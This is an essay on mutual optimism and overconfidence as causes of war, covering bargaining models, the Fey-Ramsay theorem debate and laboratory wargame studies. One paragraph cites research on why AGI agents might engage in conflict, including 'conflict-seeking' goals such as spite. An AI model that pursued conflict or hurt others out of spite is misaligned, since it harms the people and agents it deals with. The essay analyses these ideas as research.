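# Overconfidence and mutual optimism as causes of fighting, in human wargames and in AI agents

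## How expecting to win can lead to a fight that neither side needed

Mutual optimism is one of the standard explanations of war. Both parties to a dispute expect to do well in a fight, so each holds out for more than the other will give, and they fight over something they could have divided. Political scientists developed the idea for states, but it also applies to anyone who can either settle or fight, such as the parties to a lawsuit, the players of a wargame, or language-model agents. These agents are large language models given a role, a goal and a set of actions to choose from each turn.

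Because fighting is wasteful, an explanation of war has to show why the two sides could not find a settlement they both preferred before they fought. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, began from the observation that war costs both sides something, and that both know this in advance. Powell (2006) compares what the two sides have to divide to a pie that shrinks once the fighting starts. Whatever a war decides, the two sides could have agreed to the same outcome beforehand and kept what they spent on fighting. This holds even for the winner, and even when the costs are small. Fearon calls war inefficient *ex post*, meaning that both sides can look back and see an outcome they would have preferred.

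Fearon argues that many familiar explanations of war give a leader a reason to consider fighting but no reason to turn down a settlement that would be better than war. One such explanation is that no world government exists to stop states from attacking. Another is that each side expects to gain more from war than it will lose.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey had offered an answer two decades earlier. In *The Causes of War* (1973), he studied three centuries of wars and concluded that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." If both know which is stronger, the weaker one gives way and they strike a bargain, but if each thinks it is the stronger, neither gives way. According to a Hoover Institution essay on the book, Blainey thought nations based these judgements on factors including military strength, the likely behaviour of outside nations, unity at home,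 the state of the economy and memories of the last war. In his account, war settles the disagreement by testing strength in a way that neither side can dispute. In *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the book's 2025 edition, Lehmann notes that a decisive victory therefore tends to bring a longer peace.

### The bargaining range

Each side's beliefs about winning can lead to fighting by changing what it demands. Slantchev and Tarar (2011) explain in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that a state can always go to war, so it will accept no less in a negotiation than it expects to get by fighting. A little algebra, following Fearon's model, turns this into an exact condition.

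Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1 that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. Side 1 wins with probability p, and whoever wins, the sides suffer losses of c₁ and c₂, measured as shares of the prize. On average, fighting is worth p − c₁ to side 1 and 1 − p − c₂ to side 2. Side 1 therefore prefers any share above p − c₁ to a fight, and side 2 prefers to settle as long as side 1's share is below p + c₂. Every division between those two points is better for both sides than fighting, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. Its width is c₁ + c₂, so the room for a deal comes entirely from the losses that fighting would cause.

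The result holds only if the two sides can divide the prize finely and neither enjoys gambling for high stakes. Sides that dislike risk have even more room for a deal. The result also requires both sides to know p, and Blainey argues that they often do not.

So let each side go by its own win estimate, the probability of winning that it holds or states, whether or not it is correct. Call these estimates w₁ and w₂. Side 1 now demands at least w₁ − c₁ and side 2 at least w₂ − c₂. If the two demands add up to more than the whole prize, no division can meet both, and the bargaining range is gone. That happens when

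w₁ + w₂ − 1 > c₁ + c₂

The left side is the amount by which the two win estimates together exceed 100%. Mutual optimism means that this amount is above zero, but the amount rules out a deal only if it is larger than the two costs of fighting combined.

Fearon illustrates the model with a prize of $100 and a fight that costs each side $20. Using points instead of dollars, suppose the sides are in fact evenly matched. If both know it, fighting is worth 50 − 20 = 30 points to each, so both would accept any split that gives each side 30 to 70. If both believe they have a 65% chance of winning, each demands at least 45. These demands total 90 of the 100 points, so a deal is still possible. If both believe they have a 75% chance, each demands at least 55, and no deal is possible. At 70%, each demands at least 50, so both would accept only an even split.

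| Win estimates | Cost to each side | Least each side accepts | Splits that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 20 | 30 and 30 | 30 to 70 |
| 65% and 65% | 20 | 45 and 45 | 45 to 55 |
| 75% and 75% | 20 | 55 and 55 | none |
| 75% and 75% | 30 | 45 and 45 | 45 to 55 |
| 55% and 55% | 2 | 53 and 53 | none |
| 50% and 95% | 20 | 30 and 75 | none |

Mild mutual optimism therefore doesn't prevent a deal as long as the cost of fighting is high, and raising that cost can restore a deal that optimism had ruled out. When the cost is nearly zero, no deal is acceptable to both sides even if each overestimates its chances only slightly. Optimism on one side can be enough to rule out a deal, as in the last row of the table, where the other side judges the odds correctly.

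Neither side needed the fight at 75%. Each turned down 50 points because it thought fighting was worth 55, when it was actually worth 30. The winner ended up with 80 points and the loser was down 20. Both would have done better if the loser had handed over the prize without fighting.

The cost in the condition is the cost to whoever decides, measured relative to the stakes. Two generals might settle a quarrel over a fishing ground but fight over a province, even if neither general's estimate of winning changed. Leaders may also bear little of the cost themselves. *Chris Blattman on the five reasons wars happen* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022) sets out the economist's five reasons for war, and such leaders are the first. In the model, they have a small c, so even slight optimism can be enough to cause a fight.

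States can fight even when a bargaining range exists. Disagreeing with Blainey, Fearon points out that two states can agree completely about their relative power and still fight, because one misjudges how much loss the other is willing to bear and demands too much. He also names two causes of war that do not require an error about strength: commitment problems, where a side cannot be trusted to keep the deal later, and prizes that the parties cannot divide, such as a throne.

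### Overconfidence and its forms

Overconfidence is an estimate of one's chance of winning, or of one's own performance, that is higher than the facts warrant. Psychologists have used the word for several different things, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates. A student who got three questions right on a ten-question quiz but thinks he got five has overestimated his score. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when a student thinks she came top of the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure of one's beliefs, whatever they are. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, for example, the ranges are so narrow that the right answer falls inside them less than half the time.

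Moore and Healy found that overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. They gave people easy, medium and hard trivia quizzes and asked them to guess their own score and that of another participant. On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but believed they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their own scores but believed they had done better. Moore and Healy suggest that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less, and fill the gaps with what they expected beforehand. Suppose a student expects a score of 5, finds the quiz very easy, and gets 9, as does everyone else. She might guess 8 for herself and, having less to go on, 7 for the others, so she underestimates her own score and still thinks she is above average.

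This matters for fighting because winning depends on how the two sides compare. A side can overrate its own army and still expect to lose if it overrates the enemy's army more. Moore and Healy cite an experiment in which the average participant saw only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Two such contestants' estimates add up to 12%. With the costs in the example above, either would rather give up the whole prize than compete for it. A trivia quiz is very different from a war, but the finding is evidence against assuming that people are overconfident in every contest. If it also holds for fighting, mutual optimism should be most common where both sides think the task will be easy.

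Overprecision pushes a belief toward certainty, so a side that rightly thinks itself a little stronger may estimate its chance of winning at 90% when it should be 60%. It may also lead a side that rightly thinks itself a little weaker to give way too readily.

It is hard to tell afterward whether a side overestimated its chance of winning. Losing does not prove it, because a side that correctly gives itself a 70% chance will still lose about three fights in ten. Researchers can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Claims that a well-calibrated person gives 70% come true about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many estimates, and most leaders fight too few wars to provide them.

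Blainey's evidence is historical. In a passage that Lehmann quotes, he wrote that most nations entered wars with "an unjustified degree of optimism", and that each of the opposing leaders expected victory. If both leaders in a war thought they would probably win, at least one of them overestimated their chance, because the two sides' true chances add up to 100%. Mutual optimism can therefore be detected in a single war, even though calibration can't be measured from one case.

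Both leaders may have reasoned well, just as two card players who have each been dealt a strong hand both have good grounds to expect to win. Fearon lists three ways states could reach conflicting estimates. Emotion may bias them, as when leaders believe their own rhetoric about their soldiers' courage. War is complicated, so analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions. Or each side may have private information, meaning it knows something about its own strength or aims that the other does not. Fearon thinks only private information is compatible with full rationality. Slantchev and Tarar think it can keep two rational sides optimistic even after each sees that the other is also ready to fight, but *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) argues that it cannot.

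### An attack and the reasons for it

Mutual optimism is one reason two sides might fail to reach a deal, but it doesn't determine which side will start the fight. The side that attacks isn't necessarily the overconfident one.

The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 is a good case. Fearon reports that Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, as did most European observers. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty, provided that it attacked at once. Nobody on the Russian side wrote down a number, as far as his account goes, and opinions in Tokyo varied. But if "almost certainly" means something over 90%, the two estimates came to more than 140%, and a deal would have required the combined costs of war to exceed 40% of what was at stake. It is also a case of mutual optimism in which one side thought it no more likely to win than to lose.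 Fey and Ramsay make the general point that neither estimate has to be above 50% by itself as long as the pair is inconsistent. (For the pair to overshoot 100%, of course, at least one has to be.)

The Tsar and his advisers did not want war with Japan, but they refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because they did not believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan did attack, even though it had judged its prospects more realistically than Russia had. Counting attacks as a measure of overconfidence would therefore wrongly identify Japan as the overconfident side.

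A player may also attack for reasons unrelated to its odds of winning, such as wanting revenge or wanting to see the other side suffer, and may accept losses to do so. Fearon's puzzle depends on war being inefficient, which he notes in passing is true unless states enjoy fighting "for its own sake". A player has a hostile preference if it would fight where a purely self-interested player with the same win estimate and the same losses from fighting would settle. Blattman's list also keeps an intrinsic desire for revenge separate from uncertainty and misperception.

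In the 100-point example, a hostile preference has the same effect as a lower cost of fighting. Suppose one side correctly puts its chance of winning at 50%, but hurting the other side is worth 45 points to it. It will demand 50 − 20 + 45 = 75 points. A side with no ill will and a win estimate of 95% will also demand 75. Both will turn down the same offers, and either may attack if its opponent holds out for 30 points. The experimenter in a wargame therefore can't tell from the attack alone whether hostility or a high win estimate led to it.

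Blainey gave the second reason little weight. Lehmann reports his view that a "love of fighting" is no better supported than an innate love of peace and cannot explain much about war. That may well be right about nations over several centuries, but it is not much of a guide to how an individual player will act in a laboratory, where players lose little by attacking and nobody dies. It is even less of a guide to how software will act.

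In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask why intelligent, rational agents would do something that leaves them all worse off. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A companion piece, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, separates failures of information and commitment from "conflict-seeking" goals, which include both spite and a taste for risk. A taste for risk is an awkward case because a player who loves long odds may fight where a cautious one would settle, yet bear the opponent no ill will.

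A fight can also have more than one cause. Two sides that each put their own chance of winning at 65% still have 10 points of room for a deal, but that room disappears if one of them would also give up 15 points to hurt the other. With correct estimates, the same ill will would still leave 25 points to bargain over, so this fight required both the wrong estimates and the ill will.

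## Theory: can two rational sides both expect to win?

Political scientists have argued since 2007 about whether private information can keep two rational sides optimistic up to the start of a war. That year, Fey and Ramsay proved that under certain conditions mutual optimism cannot lead rational opponents to war.

### The theorem

Fey and Ramsay's proof rests on three main assumptions. The first is that war is wasteful and both sides know it. The second is that war happens only if both sides choose it, so either can settle even when the other is ready to fight. The third is that when a war is coming, this is common knowledge, meaning that both sides know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Fey and Ramsay also assume a common prior, which means that the two sides would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. In their model, the terms of the settlement may depend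 on how strong the sides are, but not on which of them asked to settle.

Fey and Ramsay show that under these assumptions, there is no equilibrium in which war occurs. An equilibrium is a pair of plans, one for each side, such that neither side could do better by changing only its own plan.

An opponent's willingness to fight is evidence that you are less likely to win. Suppose each side has a strength between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each side knows only its own strength, and the stronger side always wins. They dispute 100 points. Each side loses 20 points if they fight, whoever wins, and either can insist on an equal split instead. A side should therefore fight only if its chance of winning is above 70%.

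A side with a strength of 0.8 is stronger than 80% of possible opponents, so it might put its chance of winning at 80%. If both sides have a strength of 0.8, their estimates add up to 160% and no split would satisfy both. But opponents weaker than 0.7 will not agree to fight, so the side will only fight opponents between 0.7 and 1. It beats a third of those, so it should settle.

A side now needs a strength of 0.91 to beat 70% of the opponents still willing to fight. Once everyone below 0.91 has withdrawn, it needs 0.973. At each step, the weakest type still willing would lose to every other willing type, so it withdraws, and this continues until none is left.

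Fey and Ramsay give an example with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die, see only their own roll, and can bet on who rolled higher. The bet takes place only if both agree, and it costs each of them a small fee. Someone who rolls a 4 should realise that the other player would not bet with a 3 or less, so a 4 can at best tie. The same reasoning then rules out betting with a 5. Even a 6 is not worth betting with, because only another 6 would accept.

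The general proof adds up what the two sides expect. Averaged over all the situations in which war occurs, each side must expect at least as much from fighting as from settling. But the sides share a prior and both know when they are in one of these situations, so their average chances of winning add up to exactly 100%. Together they expect 100 points minus the costs of war if they fight, and the full 100 if they settle, so they cannot both expect at least as much from fighting. Economists had already proved, similarly, that two people cannot both expect to gain from trading a risky asset if each knows that the other expects to gain too.

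### The charge that the theorem assumes peace

Slantchev and Tarar do not dispute the mathematics, but they object to the assumption that either side can get a settlement whenever it wants one, because that assumption lets one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight.

In one of Slantchev and Tarar's examples, two evenly matched sides dispute 100 points. War would take 25 points from each, so each can expect 25 from fighting. The proposed settlement gives one side 80 points and the other 20. Both know all of this, so neither is overoptimistic. The side offered 20 would do better by fighting, and in a real dispute it would probably attack. In Fey and Ramsay's model there is still no war, because the side offered 80 can choose to settle and the other has to accept. Slantchev and Tarar remark in their *Online Appendix for “Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War”*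 (2010) that if wars worked this way, the United States could have beaten the insurgents in Iraq by declining to fight them.

The appendix also shows that war becomes possible again if a side gets a tiny bonus for standing firm when the other backs down. If a side is confident enough that the other will back down, it stands firm to collect the bonus, and occasionally its opponent does too. This can lead to war even though either side could still have stopped it.

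Slantchev and Tarar prefer the standard bargaining model, in which one side, the proposer, makes a single offer and the other either accepts it or goes to war. Suppose the proposer doesn't know how strong its opponent is. A strong opponent would win 75% of the time and a weak one 25%. If 100 points are at stake and each side gives up 20 by fighting, whoever wins, a strong opponent will accept no less than 55 points, while a weak one will accept as few as 5.

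The proposer can offer 55, which both types accept, and keep 45. Or it can make a tough offer of 5. A weak opponent accepts this, leaving the proposer with 95, but a strong one goes to war, which is worth only 25 − 20 = 5 points to the proposer. If the proposer thinks there is a 30% chance that the opponent is strong, the tough offer is worth 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 5 = 68 points on average. That is much more than 45, so a rational proposer takes the gamble and ends up at war 30% of the time. Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off. In this example, the tough offer is better whenever the chance of a strong opponent is below about 56%.

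The opponent starts the war alone by rejecting the offer. Slantchev and Tarar still regard the war as a mutual act because the proposer could have prevented it by offering 55.

Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this kind of example. Once the opponent rejects 5 points, the proposer knows that it faces a strong opponent and would gladly offer 55, but the model doesn't allow another offer. So just before the war, only one side is still optimistic. Slantchev and Tarar reply that this depends on there being only two types of opponent. If a moderately strong type is also possible, a rejection leaves the proposer unsure which of the two stronger types it faces, and it may gamble again. They add that if the proposer could always delay the war by making another offer, it would never need to make a good one.

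They also doubt that an opponent's readiness to fight is as informative as the theorem requires. Someone who is likely to lose a bet doesn't want to make it, so willingness to bet is a sign of strength. But in a crisis, a weak side has a reason to look ready to fight, because it might get a better deal. The other side cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or bluffing, so it need not lower its own win estimate by much.

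I think this objection succeeds against using the theorem as a general account of crises.

It does not affect the narrower lesson that a side able to settle on known terms should ask what kind of opponent would reject them.

### Four definitions of mutual optimism

Fey and Ramsay (2011) replied in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* that they had never meant their assumptions as a realistic picture of a crisis. They had wanted a thought experiment in which only mutual optimism could cause a war. In later work they dropped the assumption that either side can impose peace, and asked whether mutual optimism is necessary for war (war never occurs without it) or sufficient (war always follows from it).

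The answer could depend on the definition of mutual optimism, so *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2016) tested four definitions in the single-offer version of the model.

| Mutual optimism means that | Result |
|---|---|
| the proposer is confident enough to make a tough offer, and the opponent is strong | necessary and sufficient only if the opponent has no uncertainty at all |
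| both sides are strong | not necessary |
| the two win estimates add up to more than 100% | not necessary, and in one example not sufficient |
| no settlement exists that both sides prefer to fighting | always fails to be either necessary or sufficient, and may fail to be both |

The definition in the top row is Slantchev and Tarar's. Fey and Ramsay call it close to a tautology, since it counts a proposer as optimistic exactly when its beliefs lead it to risk war. Oddly, it also implies that among proposers that take this risk, the more optimistic ones fight less. War breaks out when the opponent turns out to be strong, so a proposer that correctly sees a 50% chance of a strong opponent runs a 50% risk of war, while a more optimistic one that correctly sees a 10% chance runs a 10% risk.

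The other results come from giving both sides private information. An offer then reveals something about the side that makes it. Strong proposers ask for more to show that they are strong, slightly weaker ones imitate them, and opponents reject some of these demands, which can lead to war even when the two sides' win estimates add up to less than 100%. An offer can also prevent a war, because the opponent may lower its own win estimate after seeing it. In one of Fey and Ramsay's examples, the two sides begin with win estimates of about 61.3% and 39.4%, slightly more than 100% in total, and still settle.

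These results rule out mutual optimism as a complete explanation of war, but it could still be a cause, because a cause need not be necessary or sufficient. Smoking causes lung cancer, for example, although many smokers never get it and some people who never smoked do.

The definition in the bottom row is the condition for an empty bargaining range, and it is simple when only two states of the world are possible. In state H, side A is strong and beats side B with probability pH. In state L, A is weak and wins with a lower probability, pL. A assigns probability qA to state H, and B assigns it probability qB. The costs of fighting for A and B, as shares of the prize, are cA and cB.

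A's win estimate is qA × pH + (1 − qA) × pL. B's is 1 minus the same expression with qB in place of qA. Together they exceed 100% by (qA − qB)(pH − pL), so no deal suits both sides when

(qA − qB)(pH − pL) > cA + cB

The first bracket measures how much the two sides disagree about which state they are in, and the second measures how much the state affects the outcome of a fight.

In the example of the tough offer, let B be the proposer and A the strong opponent, which knows its own strength (qA = 1). With pH = 0.75, pL = 0.25 and qB = 0.3, the left side is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. This is less than the total costs of 0.40, so a deal is still possible. The proposer would accept as little as 40 points and the opponent as little as 55. They go to war because the proposer demands more than the opponent will concede. If the proposer thought there was only a 10% chance that the opponent was strong, the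 left side would be 0.45 and no deal would suit both.

The bargaining range disappears only when the proposer puts the chance that its opponent is strong below 20%, but the proposer risks war whenever it puts that chance below 56%. Between 20% and 56%, uncertainty can cause a war even though both sides would have accepted the same deal.

### When either side can attack

*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) examines disputes in which either side alone can start a war. This reverses the inference from the 2007 theorem. If the opponent attacks, there will be a war whatever a side chooses, so its choice matters only if the opponent holds back. An opponent that holds back is probably weak, so each side should decide as if it had learned that its odds of winning were better than it thought.

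In one of their examples, two thirds of sides are sound and one third are vulnerable. Sides of the same kind are evenly matched, and a sound side beats a vulnerable one 65% of the time. Before considering what the opponent will do, a sound side puts its chance of winning at 55% and a vulnerable side at 40%. Suppose the winner of a fight gets 100 points, fighting takes 10 points from each side, and peace gives each side 50. A sound side then expects 45 points from fighting and a vulnerable side expects 30, so both prefer peace.

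One equilibrium is peaceful, but in another every sound side attacks. If sound opponents will attack anyway, a sound side's choice matters only against a vulnerable opponent, and attacking one is worth 65 − 10 = 55 points. War then breaks out in eight out of nine pairs, although no side's own information favoured it.

Two sides can also stay at peace when their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 100%. Suppose some sides can use a new weapon such as poison gas, some have only a defence against it, and some have neither. A side with only the defence puts its chance of winning at about 57%, mainly because it would usually beat a side that relies on gas. But sides with gas attack anyway, so its own choice to attack matters only against the others, and it is only evenly matched with them. Two sides with only the defence therefore hold back from fighting each other, although their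 estimates add up to 113%.

Fey and Ramsay prove that in disputes of this kind, any equilibrium with war includes some wars in which at least one side's own information favoured peace. They consider optimism on one side a better sign of the risk of war. If one possible type of one side would rather fight than accept the peace terms, every equilibrium in which the sides don't randomise carries some risk of war.

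### Private information or bias

When two sides' estimates of their chances of winning add up to more than 100%, that pair of estimates alone can't show whether the cause is private information, bias or different priors. Averaging over many pairs can help distinguish these causes.

With a common prior and no bias, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 100% on average. Some sides receive good news about their strength and others bad news, and the good and bad news cancel out across everything they might learn. In the example of sound and vulnerable sides, four pairs in nine consist of two sound sides, whose estimates add up to 110%. Another four are mixed, with a total of 95%, and one consists of two vulnerable sides, with a total of 80%, so the average across all nine pairs is 100%.

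If every side overrated its chances by 5 points, the totals would be 120%, 105% and 90%, and the average would rise to 110%. Bias in one's own favour therefore raises the average, while private information only spreads the totals around 100%. Different priors raise the average only if they tend to favour the side that holds them. Sides may still be biased when the average is 100%, because overconfidence in some can offset underconfidence in others.

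The average has to include the pairs that settled. In the example, the average for only the pairs that went to war would be 102.5%, even though nobody was biased. The estimates also have to be made before either side sees what the other does.

Two sides can be biased and still avoid war. Fey and Ramsay extended their 2007 theorem to sides that ignore bad news. Suppose a side receives a message if it is certain to win and hears nothing if it is certain to lose. A rational side would infer from silence that it will lose, but a side that ignores the silence still puts its chance of winning at 50%. In every pair, one side then puts its chance at 100% and the other at 50%. The side at 50% still prefers an equal split to fighting, so under the theorem's rules there is no fight. The theorem can fail if a side rules out the true state of the world, or if the two sides have different priors.

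In the model with a single offer, bias can be much more dangerous. Suppose 60% of opponents are strong. A proposer that knows this will offer 55 points, and there is never a war. A proposer that wrongly believes the figure is 30% will offer 5 points and go to war 60% of the time. Fey and Ramsay's finding that more optimistic proposers fight less holds when the optimism is justified, and this proposer's optimism is not.

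### Overconfidence without war, and mistakes without overconfidence

Menuet and Sekeris (2021), in *Overconfidence and conflict*, studied a war of attrition, in which both sides keep taking losses until one gives up. They found that overconfidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for conflict, but that overconfident decision-makers are more likely to start one and stay in it longer. In an earlier working paper, they modeled overconfidence as a combination of two biases, overestimation and overprecision.

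Menuet and Sekeris found that the length of a conflict may rise with overconfidence up to a point and then fall. A weaker side may win because it is overconfident, plausibly because a stronger opponent would rather give up than keep trying to outlast a side that refuses to quit. If so, overconfidence could leave the two sides worse off in total while benefiting the overconfident one.

People can also estimate their chance of winning correctly and still misjudge a war. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) models players who know how often they would win and how much they would gain on average, but ignore the connection between the two. In the model, each side is equally likely to be rich or poor, rich sides are stronger, and the winner takes everything both sides own, minus the cost of the war.

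Suppose a rich side has 100 points and a poor side has none, and the winner of a war takes the loser's points but loses 40 in the fighting. A poor side beats a rich one 20% of the time and gains 60 points when it does. It beats another poor side 50% of the time, but then loses 40 points because there is nothing to take. If its opponent is equally likely to be rich or poor, fighting gives a poor side an average of (0.2 × 60 − 0.5 × 40) ÷ 2 = −4 points, so it should stay at peace.

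A naive player instead multiplies its average chance of winning, 35%, by the average prize, 10 points. It therefore values fighting at 3.5 points and prefers war. It overlooks that the wars it is most likely to win are not worth winning. Its win estimate of 35% is correct, so a researcher who asked only for that number would not detect the mistake.

The reasoning behind the 2007 theorem also fails under this kind of neglect. In the example with strengths between 0 and 1, suppose nobody considers what an opponent's willingness to fight reveals. Everyone stronger than 0.7 then agrees to fight, and 9% of pairs go to war, even though the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning still add up to 100% on average across all pairs.

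## Wargames: do overconfident players attack more?

In a laboratory wargame, researchers can ask players what they expect before anyone fights and then see who attacks, whereas historians have to reconstruct what leaders expected before a war. Moore and Healy write that researchers have blamed overconfidence for wars, strikes, lawsuits and stock market bubbles, and that studies of overconfidence have been inconsistent. Few of those studies use wargames, and most that do come from one overlapping group of researchers.

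In an early study, *The effects of uncertainty and sex in a crisis simulation game*, McDermott and Cowden (2001) had 100 people play a wargame in same-sex pairs. Each player led a country, and the two countries were in conflict over a nearby island where oil had just been found. In each of four cycles, the players bought weapons, chose an action (which could be war), filled in questionnaires about how hostile and trustworthy each side was, and wrote messages to each other. They were not asked for forecasts. Some players were randomly assigned to receive more certain information than others about the opponent's forces.

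The certainty of the information made no detectable difference to how much the players armed or how aggressively they acted. This is only weak evidence against theories in which uncertainty about strength leads to war. A hundred players make only fifty games, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Uncertainty also doesn't make a player optimistic by itself, since someone who cannot see the other side's forces may fear that they are large.

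Men were much more likely than women to buy weapons and to act aggressively at every stage. But men played only against other men, so some of the difference may have come from men arming because their opponents were arming.

### The diamond game

In *Overconfidence in Wargames*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2006) asked players for a forecast. Each player led an imaginary country in a dispute with another over diamonds. They played on networked computers and did not know who their opponents were. A game lasted six rounds. In each round, players had 100 million game dollars to allocate and chose from a list of actions that included war and peaceful options. Players knew the odds in a battle. Everyone received $20 in real money for taking part, and winners received another $10.

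Before the game, the players predicted their final rank among 200 players, with 1 as the best. An attack counted as unprovoked if the opponent had not attacked first. The researchers had complete data for 186 players.

On average, the players predicted they would rank 72.3, about 28 places better than 100.5, the average of the ranks from 1 to 200. Most of this gap came from the men, whose predictions averaged 56.5, compared with 93.9 for the women.

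We can convert a forecast of rank into a rough win estimate. Someone who expects to come 57th out of 200 expects to finish above 143 of the other 199 players, or 72% of them. If we count finishing above a player as beating them, the averages convert as follows.

| Players | Average self-ranking | Share of the others they expected to finish above | Total for two such players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 56.5 | 72% | 144% |
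| Women | 93.9 | 53% | 107% |
| All | 72.3 | 64% | 128% |
| A group with no bias | 100.5 | 50% | 100% |

Private information alone would leave the average total at 100%, so 128% looks like bias.

The players' overconfidence may look more like bias than it is, depending on what they meant by their forecasts. Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that a majority of perfectly rational people can rank themselves above average. Suppose 200 players take a practice test that all of the best 100 pass, along with half of the rest. Each of the 150 who pass has a two-in-three chance of being in the top half, so 75% of the players correctly think they are probably better than average. If each player forecasts the rank they are equally likely to finish above or below, those who passed will say about 75 and those who failed about 150. The average forecast is then about 94, better than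 the actual average rank of about 100, even though every player reasoned correctly.

That is almost exactly the women's average in the diamond game, so their forecasts could be unbiased. Explaining the men's average without bias would require a much stranger pattern of information. Forecasts based on good information should also roughly match the results, but in the diamond game players who ranked themselves higher tended to finish lower.

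Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015), in *Does the Better‐Than‐Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, ran two experiments with tests that allow for rational self-flattery of this kind. On easy quizzes, people still placed themselves higher than a rational population interested only in money would. So overplacement does occur on some tasks, and it is a reasonable interpretation of the men's forecasts.

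The finishing ranks are an imperfect measure of skill, however. Confident players may have started more wars and finished lower because of the losses. Their predictions would still be wrong, but partly because of the wars they started after making the forecasts.

### Who attacked

War broke out in 47.8% of the games, although players chose to fight in only 5.9% of their decisions. Each game had up to twelve decisions, six per player. If every decision had carried an independent 5.9% chance of an attack, about 52% of the games would have included at least one.

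The 47 players who made unprovoked attacks had ranked themselves higher than the 137 who did not. If the two groups did not really differ, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 4.9% of the time (p = 0.049), just under the conventional 5% threshold for significance. Even if the true difference were the size observed, a repeat of the experiment with as many players would reach significance only about half the time.

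Sex could account for the whole link between confidence and attacking. Men ranked themselves higher than women and also attacked more, so attackers will have higher self-rankings on average even if confidence has no influence on anyone. If 100 men and 100 women have the average self-rankings from the diamond game, and 35 of the men and 15 of the women attack regardless of how they ranked themselves, the attackers will rank themselves about 68th on average and everyone else about 78th.

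Among men alone and among women alone, the link between confidence and attacking was not significant. It may still exist, because splitting the players by sex shrinks the samples. A difference that barely reaches significance in 184 people would typically give a p-value of about 0.16 in half of them, if it stayed the same size. The diamond game therefore does not show whether confident men attack more than other men, or whether men are just more confident and also attack more.

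The way the researchers defined an attack may also have hidden part of a real link between overconfidence and attacking. If the 184 players in the comparison were 92 complete pairs, then 44 games (47.8%) had a war, and with 47 attackers in total, only three of those wars could have had two. In nearly all the wars, one player struck first and the other counted as a non-attacker. Some of the players who were struck might have attacked a round later, and grouping them with players who never wanted a war would make attackers and non-attackers look more alike than they were.

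### One player's rank and two players' odds

Mutual optimism involves both players in a pair, but the published tests compare individual players. None of them shows whether both players in a warring pair had ranked themselves high.

Data from such a game could show whether war was more common when both players ranked themselves highly. If mutual optimism matters, a confident player should be more likely to end up at war with a confident opponent than with a modest one, because the modest opponent will concede more. The opponent's self-ranking should matter much less if confidence only makes people more aggressive. Random pairing would also help, because an opponent's self-ranking would then be unrelated to the player's own sex or personality. However, ninety-odd games may be too few to give a clear answer.

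A forecast of final rank also differs from an estimate of the chance of winning a fight. One player might expect to finish near the top by investing well and staying out of wars, while another might expect a poor finish overall but see that an opponent is undefended. Players made their forecasts before seeing each other act, so the forecasts could not reflect an opponent's forces or behaviour. Players also knew the odds in a battle, so they had less room to misjudge a fight than real leaders have. They could still misjudge what an opponent would buy, or how well they themselves would play.

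The $10 bonus makes the attacks harder to interpret. The bonus goes entirely to the winner, and game dollars lost in battle are worth nothing after the session. If a player thinks she has an even chance of winning the game if both sides stay at peace, peace is worth $5 to her. If she thinks she has a 55% chance of winning a war, war is worth $5.50 and she should attack, however many game dollars it wastes. A player who has fallen behind has even more reason to fight. If he has only a 20% chance of winning in peace and correctly estimates a 35% chance in war, he should attack, and he is not overconfident.

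In *Dead Certain*, which reports their next experiment, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) acknowledge that players in the diamond game, a competitive wargame, may have been trying to win rather than choosing the strategy they thought most appropriate.

### Testosterone, fingers and narcissism

The researchers suspected that testosterone might make people overconfident and aggressive. Across all players in the diamond game, those with more testosterone expected to do better. But men have far more testosterone than women, and among players of the same sex, testosterone was not related to how well they expected to do.

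McDermott, Johnson and colleagues' *Testosterone and Aggression in a Simulated Crisis Game* (2007) has the same problem with attacks. Players with more testosterone were more aggressive, but men had about five times as much testosterone as women and also fought more, so testosterone would correlate with aggression whatever the real cause. The study had 186 subjects in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the same number as the diamond game, so it probably reports the same experiment.

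They also found that men were more likely than women to lose the fights they got into. Overconfidence would produce this result if men attacked at odds that women would have declined. So would a taste for risk, or a wish to hurt the opponent that outweighed poor odds. Comparing a player's estimate of their chance of winning at the moment of attack with the actual odds would help to separate these explanations, but a forecast of rank made before the game can't replace that estimate.

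McIntyre, Barrett and colleagues (2007), in *Finger length ratio (2D : 4D) and sex differences in aggression*, studied unprovoked attacks by 176 players in a simulated war game. They measured the ratio of index finger length to ring finger length, which tends to be lower in men and which many researchers treat as a sign of testosterone exposure before birth. Men and players with lower ratios were more likely to attack, and each association held after controlling for the other. Many of the same researchers worked on the diamond game study, and many of the players may be the same too, so this is better read as a companion study than as independent confirmation.

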